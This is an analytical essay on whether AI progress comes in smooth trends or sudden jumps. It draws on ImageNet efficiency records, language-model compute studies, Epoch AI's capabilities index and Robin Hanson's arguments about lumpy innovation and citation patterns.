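Batch normalisation alone cut the number of training steps by a little more than half. The 14-fold reduction also required a higher learning rate, no dropout, better shuffling of the images and several smaller changes. The higher learning rate was the most important of these, and batch normalisation made it possible. When Ioffe and Szegedy raised the original network's learning rate fivefold, its weights grew too large for the computer to represent.

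If the compute required halves every 16 months, a 14-fold saving equals about five years of progress. Meanwhile, the best published top-5 error fell only from 4.94% to 4.82%.

The saving was much less visible at lower accuracy. In 2015 and 2016, networks with batch normalisation, such as the ResNets, set no record for reaching AlexNet's accuracy with the least compute. The figure is also large partly because the baseline run was so long. Ioffe and Szegedy used batches of 32 images, so its 31 million steps amount to nearly 800 passes through the training set, compared with AlexNet's 90. Most of those passes went on the last small gains in accuracy, where a faster method can save the most compute.

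### Why a large advance may look small

Ryan Greenblatt's *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* uses batch normalisation as its main example. The best ImageNet score had improved smoothly for years, although Greenblatt could list only about ten advances that mattered, one of which was more compute. He thought researchers' incentives explained part of the smoothness. A team that wants to publish a new record has to beat the old one, but gains little from beating it by a wide margin. If the team stops as soon as it is ahead, a large advance first appears as a small improvement in the best score, and other teams achieve the rest of the improvement later. Greenblatt thought ResNet was probably an exception.

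He concluded that smooth progress on benchmarks is a poor guide to future periods of heavy investment, when researchers may have different incentives. A company that expects to profit from a much better system has no reason to stop after narrowly beating the record.

The example supports him less well than it first appears. The 4.94% record came from another team's paper in the same month, so the small margin partly reflects a close race. Ioffe and Szegedy's 4.82% was a substantial improvement on the 2014 contest winner's 6.67%, equal to about half of the fall in log error between the 2014 and 2015 winners. They also averaged predictions from six networks and 144 crops of each picture, which suggests they wanted to do more than just pass the record. On the other hand, they wrote that they had not explored everything the technique could do.

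Readers who replied to Greenblatt mostly accepted that incentives add intermediate points to a curve, but disagreed about what follows. One thought this wouldn't prevent a sudden jump just before human-level AI. Another thought the incentives behind ImageNet were similar to those that will produce human-level AI, since in both cases many people will work hard for even tiny improvements, and that the stage of a technology mattered more. The first aeroplanes that could fly more than a few kilometres were a sudden advance, while each year's airliners are only slightly better than the last. On this view, whether AI will jump depends on whether human-level systems come from a few new ideas or from a mature technology.

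Another commenter suggested that researchers may not search for ideas efficiently, so a simple and powerful discovery could come late even in a crowded field, but admitted that most fields with heavy investment seem to be searched well. Someone else doubted that ImageNet scores were still worth interpreting, because a newer model could get 97% top-5 accuracy without training on the benchmark's categories.

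Greenblatt's mechanism is plausible, but one example can't establish how often it operates. Direct evidence would require the results that teams could have published but didn't. But batch normalisation does show that efficiency can improve in large steps while the error record stays smooth. The ordinary reading holds only if the efficiency record is smooth too, and on ImageNet that record consists of five uneven steps.

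### Language models: two changes or many

Language models have attracted far more money than image classifiers in recent years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper led by Anson Ho, estimated that better methods had reduced the compute language models need by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. That is a halving time of about eight months, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for images.

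Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which changes produced this gain. They removed improvements from a small modern network and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most individual improvements saved less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the change of basic architecture, together saved a factor of 7.9 at this small scale. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the savings partly overlapped.

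The large gains came from two changes whose value grew with compute. The first replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, with the Transformer, which compares many pieces at once. The second was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model it was introduced with. The table shows the savings that Gundlach and colleagues calculated for 2023 compute budgets.

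| Change | Saving in compute | Share of total log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

This record is much more concentrated than ImageNet's, where the largest step contributed 39%. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress "appears more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest".

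Their result also explains how a single change can resemble steady progress. Suppose that the avoidable part of a model's error falls as compute^(−a) with an old method and as compute^(−b) with a new one, where b is larger than a. The compute saved by switching to the new method then grows in proportion to

compute^(b/a − 1)

If developers increase compute by a constant factor each year, the saving from using a fixed modern design instead of an LSTM also grows by a constant factor, even without further improvements to the design. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the design's efficiency would appear to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, halving the relative compute it needs about every 17 months. The same design would start with a twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer and show no further improvement.

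This problem affects the ImageNet studies differently. Hernandez and Brown held accuracy fixed, so growing compute budgets could not create their 16-month trend, and each step in it came from a different network. Erdil and Besiroglu compared networks at the sizes their developers used. Compute rose over time in their data, and some gains that depend on scale would appear in their formula as gains from the passing of time.

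The 72% share for the Transformer is uncertain because it rests on a long extrapolation. The experiments used networks with at most 29 million weights, and Gundlach and colleagues extended the trends to compute budgets about a million times larger than the smallest in their fit. They also had less published guidance on how to tune LSTMs at different sizes, so they may have underestimated how well LSTMs perform. Their total of 3,360 is smaller than the earlier 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Even if small improvements accounted for all of that difference, the two large changes would still make up about 72% of the log gain.

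Evidence also conflicts on whether better designs change the exponent at all. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured how error fell as they added training data in translation, language, images and speech. Better models had lower error at every dataset size, but they did not appear to improve faster with more data. If the same holds for compute, a new design reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, and efficiency keeps improving only if researchers keep finding new ideas. However, Hestness and colleagues varied data, while Gundlach and colleagues compared specific designs as compute increased.

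The NanoGPT speedrun is an example of progress through many small gains. In this public contest, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. At one stage they had cut the training time 15-fold with 21 innovations in the training procedure, the architecture, the number format and the code, an average speed-up of only 14% per innovation. Because the contest measures time, it also rewards better use of the hardware. Everyone started from a Transformer, so the contest is good evidence that people can make steady progress within an established design, but it doesn't show how much progress comes from changing the design.

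Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked directly for a trend break. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single measure of capability. By this measure, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, but the figure ranged from no fall to 50-fold, depending largely on which family of models they used to estimate the effect of compute. They also had to assume that better methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, an assumption that Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

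Ho and colleagues tested for a trend break in the capability of the best models, without subtracting the growth in compute. The most likely break was in April 2024, a few months before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress afterwards was 1.95 times as fast as before, just under the twofold increase they had set as their threshold. When they ran the test on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The result suggests a slope change like the one in ImageNet after 2012, but the test gives too many false alarms to confirm it.

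## Was the surge in resources a cause or a consequence?

The surge was both a cause and a consequence of progress on ImageNet. The compute behind leading AI systems began to grow faster in about 2010, so AlexNet's win in 2012 did not start the surge. But most of the money arrived after the win, partly because of it. Growth in compute can explain part of the later fall in ImageNet error, but this does not show that the fall was ordinary, because compute was also growing faster than its earlier trend.

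### Compute across the field

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022. To be included, a system had to learn from data, improve on the best earlier results and be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. They then fitted straight lines to the log of compute.

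| Period | Systems | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 | 1.5 times |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 | 1.5 times |
| 2010–22 | 98 | 5.6 | 4.4 times |
| 2012–22 | 91 | 5.7 | 4.3 times |

Until about 2010, training compute grew at roughly the rate of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After that, it grew more than fourfold a year, much faster than chips improved.

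Sevilla and colleagues saw a change of slope at the transition, but no jump. They put the change in 2010, but moving it to 2012 hardly affects either rate. Only seven of the systems date from 2010 and 2011, too few to determine the year. The fitted lines join up better in 2010, when the new line starts at about five times the level where the old one ends. In 2012 the gap would be about 30-fold, although systems from the same year often differ by more than that.

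Model sizes show no jump in 2012 either. Sevilla and two co-authors had earlier collected the number of weights in 139 systems. According to Sevilla and colleagues' summary of the results, the number doubled every 18 to 24 months between 2000 and 2021 in every field covered except language models, where the doubling time fell to between four and eight months at some point between 2016 and 2018.

The number of weights is a poor guide to compute, though. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, had fewer weights than AlexNet but took nearly 100,000 times as much compute to train. ImageNet's fixed size may also have limited how large a network was worth training on it.

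### How the break moves into the inputs

The table compares ImageNet progress with these trends by dividing the yearly fall in the log of the winning error by the yearly rise in the log of compute. It assumes that compute began growing faster in 2012.

| | 2010–11 | 2012–15 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in log of error | 0.09 | 0.51 | 5.7 times |
| Yearly rise in log of compute | 0.42 | 1.46 | 3.4 times |
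| Fall in log of error per unit rise in log of compute | 0.21 | 0.35 | 1.7 times |

Most of the acceleration disappears from the last row, as Hanson's argument predicts, but the second row now contains a large break. Someone who knew exactly how error depends on compute and extended the old compute trend would still have badly underestimated progress. Adjusting for resources explains why the error fell faster, but not why people suddenly used so much more compute.

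The result also depends on when compute sped up. If the fast growth began in 2010, compute was already rising by about 1.5 log units a year during the first two contests, and dividing by compute growth leaves the whole 5.7-fold acceleration. An early surge is harder to call a consequence of AlexNet, but it also explains the timing of the break less well.

The calculation is only an illustration, because it uses field-wide trends instead of the contest winners' actual compute. The 2010 and 2011 winners used hand-designed features and may not have followed those trends.

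### The causal objection

Suppose a farmer buys a new seed that grows on poor soil, then doubles both the land farmed and the harvest. The yield per hectare is unchanged, but without the seed, nobody would have farmed the extra land.

An advocate of the lumpy reading can argue that AlexNet improved image recognition partly by attracting the money and hardware behind later networks. If so, dividing later progress by compute removes part of the effect that the comparison was meant to measure.

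Investment in AI rose sharply after AlexNet, which Hernandez and Brown credit with starting the wave of interest in neural networks. According to figures they cite, annual private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. Over the same period, investment through public offerings, mergers and acquisitions rose from $5 billion to $23 billion, and US government spending on AI contracts rose from about $150 million to $728 million. These totals cover all of AI and don't show how much of the increase was due to AlexNet. But Hernandez and Brown think the money probably helped to keep up the rate of algorithmic progress, so the surge may have improved methods as well as paying for compute.

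Defenders of the ordinary reading have a good answer for the early part of the surge, since much of what people associate with AlexNet already existed. According to Sevilla and colleagues, researchers were recommending graphics processors for machine learning in 2005 and training convolutional networks on them by 2006. By 2008 others had used them to train support vector machines, the kind of classifier that AlexNet's rivals used. A network from 2009 had 100 million weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million.

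Interest in deep learning was also growing outside image recognition. In 2010 a neural network beat all its competitors on a language task based on text from the Wall Street Journal. Between 2009 and early 2012, leading speech recognition laboratories came to believe that deep learning would bring major advances in their field. The chips came from the video game industry, so demand from AI researchers does not explain why cheap, fast hardware was available.

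The ordinary reading can also be defended without knowing what caused the surge. A forecaster who can see inputs rising should expect better results, whatever the reason for the rise. On the trend from 2010, a milestone system in September 2012 would have used about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations. AlexNet used about eight times as many, which is within the usual scatter, but about 800 times as many as the trend before 2010 would imply.

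However, nobody in 2012 had these trend lines. The earliest count of modern training compute that Sevilla and colleagues review is from 2018. It covered 15 systems and gave a doubling time of 3.4 months, while a 2021 analysis gave a doubling time of more than two years for the period since 2018. Even people trying to measure the input trend therefore got very different estimates. A forecaster in 2012 would also have had to guess how much a neural network's performance on photographs would improve with more compute. The rise in inputs might have been a useful warning, but it was much easier to see in hindsight.

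### The 2012 result and the later gains

The causal objection does not apply to the 2012 result, because AlexNet could not have attracted the resources used to build it. The objection could apply to the gains from 2013 to 2017, which came during the surge. Sevilla and colleagues estimate from 25 systems that training compute in computer vision doubled every 6.0 months between 2009 and 2022. Some of this growth would probably have happened without AlexNet, given the earlier work on graphics processors, but nobody can observe how much.

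Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 35% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 to compute. On that estimate, subtracting compute would wrongly remove about a third of the improvement if AlexNet caused all the growth in compute, and about a sixth if it caused half.

Researchers are a harder input to count. The better methods came from a field that had grown, so some of the 65% credited to algorithms may also be a result of the surge. Hernandez and Brown cite a study of chip-making that found that keeping transistor density doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Steady progress can therefore depend on rapidly growing effort. A similar measure for ImageNet would require a yearly count of people working on image recognition, which doesn't seem to exist.

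The most extreme spending came too late to explain much of the fall in ImageNet error. Sevilla and colleagues identify a separate group of very large systems, mostly from companies, that begins with AlphaGo in late 2015. These needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of their time, and AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million by one rough estimate. By the end of 2015, the winning ImageNet entry's error rate had already fallen to 3.6%.

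### Effective compute from 2012 to 2018

Hernandez and Brown combined compute and efficiency in a single estimate. They wanted to know how far people would have had to scale up the methods of 2012 to match the largest systems of 2018. Scaling up meant adding compute, weights and data, with some tuning but no cleverer ideas. Compute for the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, and image classifiers had become 25 times more efficient by 2018, so

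effective compute growth = 300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

On a log scale, about 80% of this growth came from compute and 20% from efficiency.

Hernandez and Brown also separated the effect of better hardware from that of spending more and using more chips at once. They assumed hardware improved at the original Moore's law rate, which implies an eightfold gain over six years. The table uses that assumption to divide the total.

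| Source of growth, 2012–18 | Growth | Share of log total |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 8 times | 13% |
| More spending and more chips in parallel | 37,500 times | 67% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 25 times | 20% |
| Effective compute | 7.5 million times | 100% |

The argument that hardware was improving anyway applies only to the first row. Most of the growth came from decisions to buy or rent more chips and from better ways of using them together, and the biggest increases came after deep learning began producing results. Compute's 80% share therefore includes a good deal of growth that might not have happened without AlexNet and later successes.

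Hernandez and Brown call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper. It combines a 300,000-fold increase in compute for the largest AI runs of any kind, the biggest of which trained programs to play games, with a 25-fold gain in efficiency for image classifiers at AlexNet's level of accuracy, so it is not an estimate for ImageNet. If compute for vision systems doubled every six months, it grew about 4,100-fold in six years. With the same gain in efficiency, compute would account for 72% of the log total and efficiency for 28%.

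The efficiency figure may also be too low for the largest systems, since machine translation improved much faster than image classification. It leaves out savings from new capabilities. Multiplying the original estimate by 100, Hernandez and Brown's guess for one such saving, would raise the share due to better methods from 20% to 38%.

### The acceleration of 2024

The same question applies to a more recent break. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, maintains a capabilities index that combines test scores using the method of Ho and colleagues. The index sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

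Epoch AI fitted two straight lines, meeting at a break, to the 17 models that set a record among 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit put the break on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards. That is 1.85 times as fast, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration in its summary. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI did not test whether a smooth exponential curve would fit equally well, and Ho and colleagues note that a real acceleration may be more gradual than a single break.

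Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several kinds of trend on four measures of capability. Progress sped up on three of them, and the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump, followed by progress that was two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier results, so one would have been hard to detect. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers, and progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

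Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the record rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, about 8.4 points above the trend for models without reasoning. That put it roughly 1.3 years ahead of the trend, compared with three to six years for AlexNet.

Total training compute does not seem to explain the acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. We can't tell from an average whether growth changed in 2024, but estimates for individual models suggest there was no matching surge. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, only 1.7 times its figure for GPT-4o, yet GPT-5 scored 20 points more than the GPT-4o version released nine months earlier. xAI's Grok 4 used perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ operations, over seven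 times as many as GPT-5, and scored slightly less.

These estimates are rough. The plausible range for GPT-5's compute is 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, and the GPT-4o figure was inferred from benchmark scores, which makes the comparison partly circular. Even so, compute would have to be badly undercounted to explain a gain that would have taken more than two years at the old rate.

The total can hide a change in how developers use compute. Reasoning models depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards it for success. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as the initial training for OpenAI's o3, and somewhere between 10% and 100% as much for Grok 4. Suppose that a developer starts at 1% and increases this stage tenfold each time:

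| Reinforcement learning, relative to initial training | Total compute, relative to initial training | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase barely affects the total, but the third raises it more than fivefold. Spending rises sooner than the number of operations, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes that it achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's top speed, compared with 15% to 35% for initial training.

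Models also began to use more compute when answering questions. For example, the index score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from a setting that let it use up to 64,000 tokens, or pieces of words, to reason. In the September 2026 data, GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 143.6. That gap equals about a year of progress at the recent rate, although the two models may differ in other ways besides how long they reason.

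Reinforcement learning and compute at answering time probably account for a large part of the acceleration. Nobody can yet say how large, because both increased within a few months of models learning to produce long chains of reasoning. As in 2012, cause and consequence are hard to separate, because extra compute at answering time became much more useful once developers learned to train models to use it. Success has also brought in resources. According to Epoch AI, rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world as a whole.

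Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, suggests that the acceleration may be temporary because developers are scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. Popst doubts that AI assistance to researchers was the cause, since by this account the acceleration came at least 18 months before coding models were much help. The table above supports the idea that cheap gains from reinforcement learning must run out.

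Other sources of growth have limits too. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects these to reach their maximum useful length, about nine months, around 2027. But the capabilities record had not slowed by mid-2026. It rose by 12.5 points in the ten months between GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, slightly faster than the average since reasoning models arrived.

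## How much one benchmark can show

The ImageNet record is weak evidence about AI progress in general, because people chose it as an example after seeing how striking it was. Deep learning also improved speech recognition, object detection and translation within a few years, so progress sped up across a large area. But these gains had a common cause, which makes them more like one big event than several separate ones.

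In his 2019 reply, Hanson said that every large area contains subareas that happen to progress faster than the rest. If so, ImageNet is evidence that AI advances are lumpy only if the fast subarea was unusually large or if such subareas are unusually common in AI.

### How far the gains spread

Speech recognition had been improving quickly before deep learning, according to *Performance trends in AI* (2017), but progress on conversational speech was levelling off with error rates still well above 10%. In 2011, a year before AlexNet, performance jumped when researchers combined deep networks with hidden Markov models, the usual statistical method for modelling speech. It kept improving after that. Results from the dictation company Nuance roughly fit an exponential trend, and by 2015 the Chinese company Baidu had progressed even faster on Mandarin.

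About a year after AlexNet, R-CNN broke the slow trend in object detection on the PASCAL VOC test. In translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold saving in compute over three years by comparing the Transformer with seq2seq, an earlier neural network. At the ImageNet rate, with the compute needed halving every 16 months, three years would have brought only a fivefold saving. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the same research, reports that efficiency also improved faster in the games Go and Dota 2 than on ImageNet, though over shorter periods.

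Seq2seq was already a deep network, so the 61-fold saving in translation compute measures progress within deep learning, not the switch to it. The Transformer is also one of the best-known advances in AI, and a comparison that ends with a famous success tends to show a fast rate.

*More on progress in image recognition* (2017) plots the log of the error on six image benchmarks. The error fell on all of them, except possibly a set of handwritten digits, and some of the plots followed a clear straight line. The graphs show that fast progress was not confined to ImageNet, but they can't show a break with earlier methods because most of the results came from deep learning.

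Progress in much of machine perception therefore sped up within a few years, along with progress in translation and some games. Algorithms don't usually seem to improve like that. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) reports mostly incremental improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve on a scale of years, although the data were often noisy. Gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware.

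The area of fast progress looks much smaller in data on the economy. In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson described a dataset of about 800 kinds of US jobs, in which people rated how automated each job was, from one to five, at various times over 20 years. About 25 mundane variables predicted half of the variation in automation between jobs, and this pattern hardly changed over the period. When a job became more automated, its wages and number of workers barely changed.

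Deep learning had therefore had no obvious effect on these figures by 2019. However, most automation has nothing to do with AI research, and the ratings don't separate the two. They also predate the language models of the 2020s. In 2019, a forecaster could reasonably have called the fast area large based on research results or small based on jobs.

### Choosing a case because it is striking

The way someone chooses a benchmark affects how much a jump on it can show. Suppose, using invented numbers, a jump as large as AlexNet's has a 2% chance on a given benchmark in a given year if AI progress is ordinary, and a 10% chance if it is lumpy. If a forecaster picks one benchmark and one year in advance and then sees a jump, the evidence favours lumpiness by 5 to 1.

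Now suppose that the forecaster looks back over many benchmark-years and reports only the most striking one. The forecaster will have a jump to report if at least one occurred, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the yearly chance of a jump and n is the number of benchmark-years, which the example treats as independent.

| Benchmark-years searched | Chance of at least one jump, ordinary progress | Chance of at least one jump, lumpy progress | Odds in favour of lumpiness |
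|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 5 to 1 |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 3.6 to 1 |
| 20 | 33% | 88% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 50 | 64% | 99% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100 | 87% | Almost 100% | 1.2 to 1 |

With 50 benchmark-years to choose from, someone would probably find a striking example even if progress were ordinary. A jump on a benchmark chosen in advance would raise a person's confidence in lumpiness from 50% to 83%, but seeing the largest jump from 50 benchmark-years would raise it only to 61%.

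It would be better to count every jump in the whole record, including the years when nothing happened. With the same invented numbers, k jumps in 50 benchmark-years give odds in favour of lumpiness of

5ᵏ × (0.90 / 0.98)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

| Jumps in 50 benchmark-years | What the full record favours |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary progress, 13 to 1 |
| 2 | Ordinary progress, 2.4 to 1 |
| 3 | Lumpy progress, 2.3 to 1 |
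| 5 | Lumpy progress, 68 to 1 |

A single jump is therefore weak evidence for lumpy progress if nobody reports the other 49 benchmark-years, but strong evidence against it if those years are found to have had no jumps.

Deep learning spread across many tasks, so jumps on different benchmarks may not be independent. Suppose that five of the 50 benchmark-years had jumps. If the jumps were independent, they would favour lumpiness by 68 to 1. If one underlying advance caused all five, we should arguably count them as one event alongside 45 quiet benchmark-years, and the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of ordinary progress. This second calculation understates the evidence for lumpiness because it ignores the size of the advance, and an advance that transforms five tasks is larger than one that transforms a single task.

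ImageNet falls between a benchmark chosen in advance and one chosen for its result. It was an unusually large and difficult test in 2010, so someone could have picked it before AlexNet. But it was new, and a forecaster in 2009 would more likely have picked PASCAL VOC, where the classification record improved gradually until the contest ended in 2012.

A study of many records avoids some of this selection. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) fits a statistical model to improvements in speedrunning records (the fastest times for finishing a video game) and applies the same kind of model to machine learning benchmarks. The model implies that at most one improvement in fifty exceeds an order of magnitude, so sudden large gains are rare but possible. The paper calls this only a weak suggestion.

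AlexNet's gain was between four and seven times the previous year's, depending on the scale, so it may not have been extreme even by this standard. We can't be sure, because we have only one earlier gain to compare it with.

### Why one large event may change little

Hanson made a related argument about AlphaGo Zero, that one big gain in AI should barely change estimates of how lumpy AI is. In the same way, one very large terrorist attack, such as those of 11 September 2001, or one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how the sizes of such events are distributed. He thought two big AI gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

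The comparison works because attacks and earthquakes both have long records that already include a few very large events. Suppose that advances in a field follow a power law, so that the share of them more than x times as large as the smallest one counted is

x⁻ᵃ

A smaller value of a means large advances are more common. The standard estimate of a is the number of advances divided by the sum of their ln(x) values.

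The next table also uses invented numbers. The earlier advances give an estimate of 2, which implies that one advance in 2,500 is more than 50 times as large as the smallest. The forecaster then sees an advance exactly 50 times as large as the smallest and updates the estimate.

| Earlier advances on record | New estimate of a | New estimate of how often advances exceed 50 times the smallest |
|---|---|---|
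| 10 | 1.23 | 1 in 125 |
| 100 | 1.87 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 1.99 | 1 in 2,400 |

Hanson's argument depends on whether AI belongs in the same record as other innovations. If it does, AlexNet is one more entry in a very long list, and adding one large advance to a record of 1,000 hardly changes how common such advances look. If AI is different, the list is short and each large advance counts for much more. Adding one to a record of only ten makes such advances look 20 times as common.

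In a discussion with AI Impacts, Hanson considered the possible objection that researchers have found only small lumps so far because they have not yet reached the essential parts of intelligence, and that the "mother lode" is still to be found. He answered that this would require intelligence to be simple, with perhaps ten large pieces instead of 100,000 small ones. In schools, companies and whole countries, most of the value of people's tools comes from many specialised ones and little from the most general. If innovation improves each tool by some percentage, most improvements will be small because most tools contribute little on their own.

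Deep learning is some evidence against this view, because one general method replaced many specialised ones in vision, speech and translation. Hanson might reply that these tasks are all still narrow compared with running a company or surviving as an insect.

Yudkowsky was unhappy with such replies. He understood Hanson to be saying that current systems are immature and narrow, and that things will change once they become general. He asked what would change Hanson's mind, short of the world ending. Hanson named a second big lump soon after the first, and unusual patterns in research citations.

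### Whether the Transformer was the second lump

If two jumps were independent and a forecaster had chosen both benchmarks in advance, the invented odds of 5 to 1 would become 25 to 1. The most obvious candidate for a second jump is the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

The transformer also has a good claim to being a very large advance, since Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. The design spread well beyond translation, to language models in general and to image classification. If it counts, AI had two very large advances within five years, or three in twelve years if the reasoning models of 2024 count too.

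There are also good reasons not to count the Transformer as a second lump. It is another deep network, trained with backpropagation on the same kinds of chip, so it is partly a consequence of the first advance. Its benefits also grew over several years, as companies spent more on compute.

Hanson does not seem to have changed his mind. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), he described very lumpy technological advances as "quite rare". He had also told AI Impacts about an analysis of AlphaGo, though he had forgotten who did it. It found that Go programs had jumped above their trend over time, but not above their trend relative to computing resources. If other jumps also disappear after accounting for compute, AlexNet and the Transformer would be weak evidence for lumpy advances.

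The Transformer is probably a second lump in efficiency, though how much compute it saved is uncertain. It is less clearly a second jump in performance. Because it grew out of the first advance, it should be weaker evidence for lumpy progress than an independent advance would be.

### The citation test

Hanson also proposed looking at how unequally researchers cite one another's papers. Important papers usually get more citations than minor ones, so citations should be more unequally distributed in a field where a few large advances provide most of the progress.

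The proposal rests on a finding Hanson took from a review in *Science*. To compare fields, researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 60 citations in a field that averages 20 scores 3, as does one with 15 in a field that averages 5. After this adjustment, the distributions for most fields follow the same curve. Hanson told AI Impacts that even mathematics follows it, although people think of the field as a few powerful results. The most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations.

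He predicted that recent machine learning papers would not be much more unequal than papers in most other fields have been throughout history. If they were, he would take that as evidence that machine learning is unusually lumpy.

Hanson recognized that the test could fail if citations depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. For example, three advances in one field might be worth 1, 2 and 3 units of progress, while three in another are worth 1, 10 and 100. If researchers cite the best, second-best and third-best papers at the same relative rates in both fields, the citations will look identical even though the second field is much lumpier. Hanson thought this would be surprising, so he wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies between fields before accepting it.

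The review's explanation of the common curve makes this problem more serious. In that explanation, each paper has some appeal of its own, but researchers are also more likely to cite a paper that already has many citations and less likely to cite it as it ages. If these two habits largely determine the curve's shape, that shape could be the same everywhere, whatever the sizes of the underlying advances.

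A reader of Hanson's blog also objected that much of the progress in computing happens inside companies and armed forces, which may keep their most important advances secret. The reply was that people who call machine learning lumpy base this on published results, so the test can use published results too. That is a fair answer to claims about AlexNet, whose creators published their design, but not to claims about future secret advances. The same reader suggested that citation patterns look alike across fields because universities produce most of the citations in every field.

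Another reader thought AI progress might become lumpy only when systems can improve themselves, in which case past citations would show nothing unusual. Hanson later suggested that patent values and citations might be a more direct measure.

Nobody seems to have published the comparison Hanson asked for. Very high citation counts for a few famous machine learning papers would not be enough, because the field has grown and its average citation count has probably risen. A proper test would need the whole distribution of citations, adjusted by field and year. Until someone runs that test, the uniform curve gives the ordinary reading some support, but less than Hanson suggests, because the curve may not measure the size of advances at all.

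### Discontinuities in other technologies

Another way to avoid relying on one case is to count jumps across many technologies. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridges to superconductors.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | Robust | Robust and at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
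| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

The 88 discontinuities came from only 63 events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. Ten events produced the 14 discontinuities that were both robust and equal to at least a century of progress. On average, these 14 provided about 14% of the total progress in a trend, and 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind.

These figures are too high to apply to technology in general, because AI Impacts began with inventions that looked discontinuous, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and then searched for data on them. It also offered the public a bounty for further suggestions. It therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound for similar trends, although it may have missed jumps in trends it studied only for limited periods.

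The kind of measure matters as well. Of the 88 discontinuities, 73 came from 16 measures of a feature that people value in a product but that is far from the product's whole purpose, such as the height of a building. Six other trends measured how well a product did its main job, and they had two discontinuities in total, neither as large as a century of progress at the previous rate. An image classifier's error rate is arguably more like these six measures than like the height of a building.

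None of the AI cases contained a jump equal to ten years of progress. The best chess programs made no such jump between 1984 and 2018, and AI Impacts calculated that AlexNet didn't either.

Inputs matter because an advance can be enormous on a technical measure but ordinary in cost-effectiveness. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight. AI Impacts found no clear progress in their cost-effectiveness, though its evidence on cost was weak.

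The same research contains precedents for ImageNet's change of slope:

| Measure | Advance at about the time of the change | Old rate | New rate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years | 2.4 times |
| Aircraft speed record | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 times |
| Highest superconducting temperature | A new ceramic material, 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 times |
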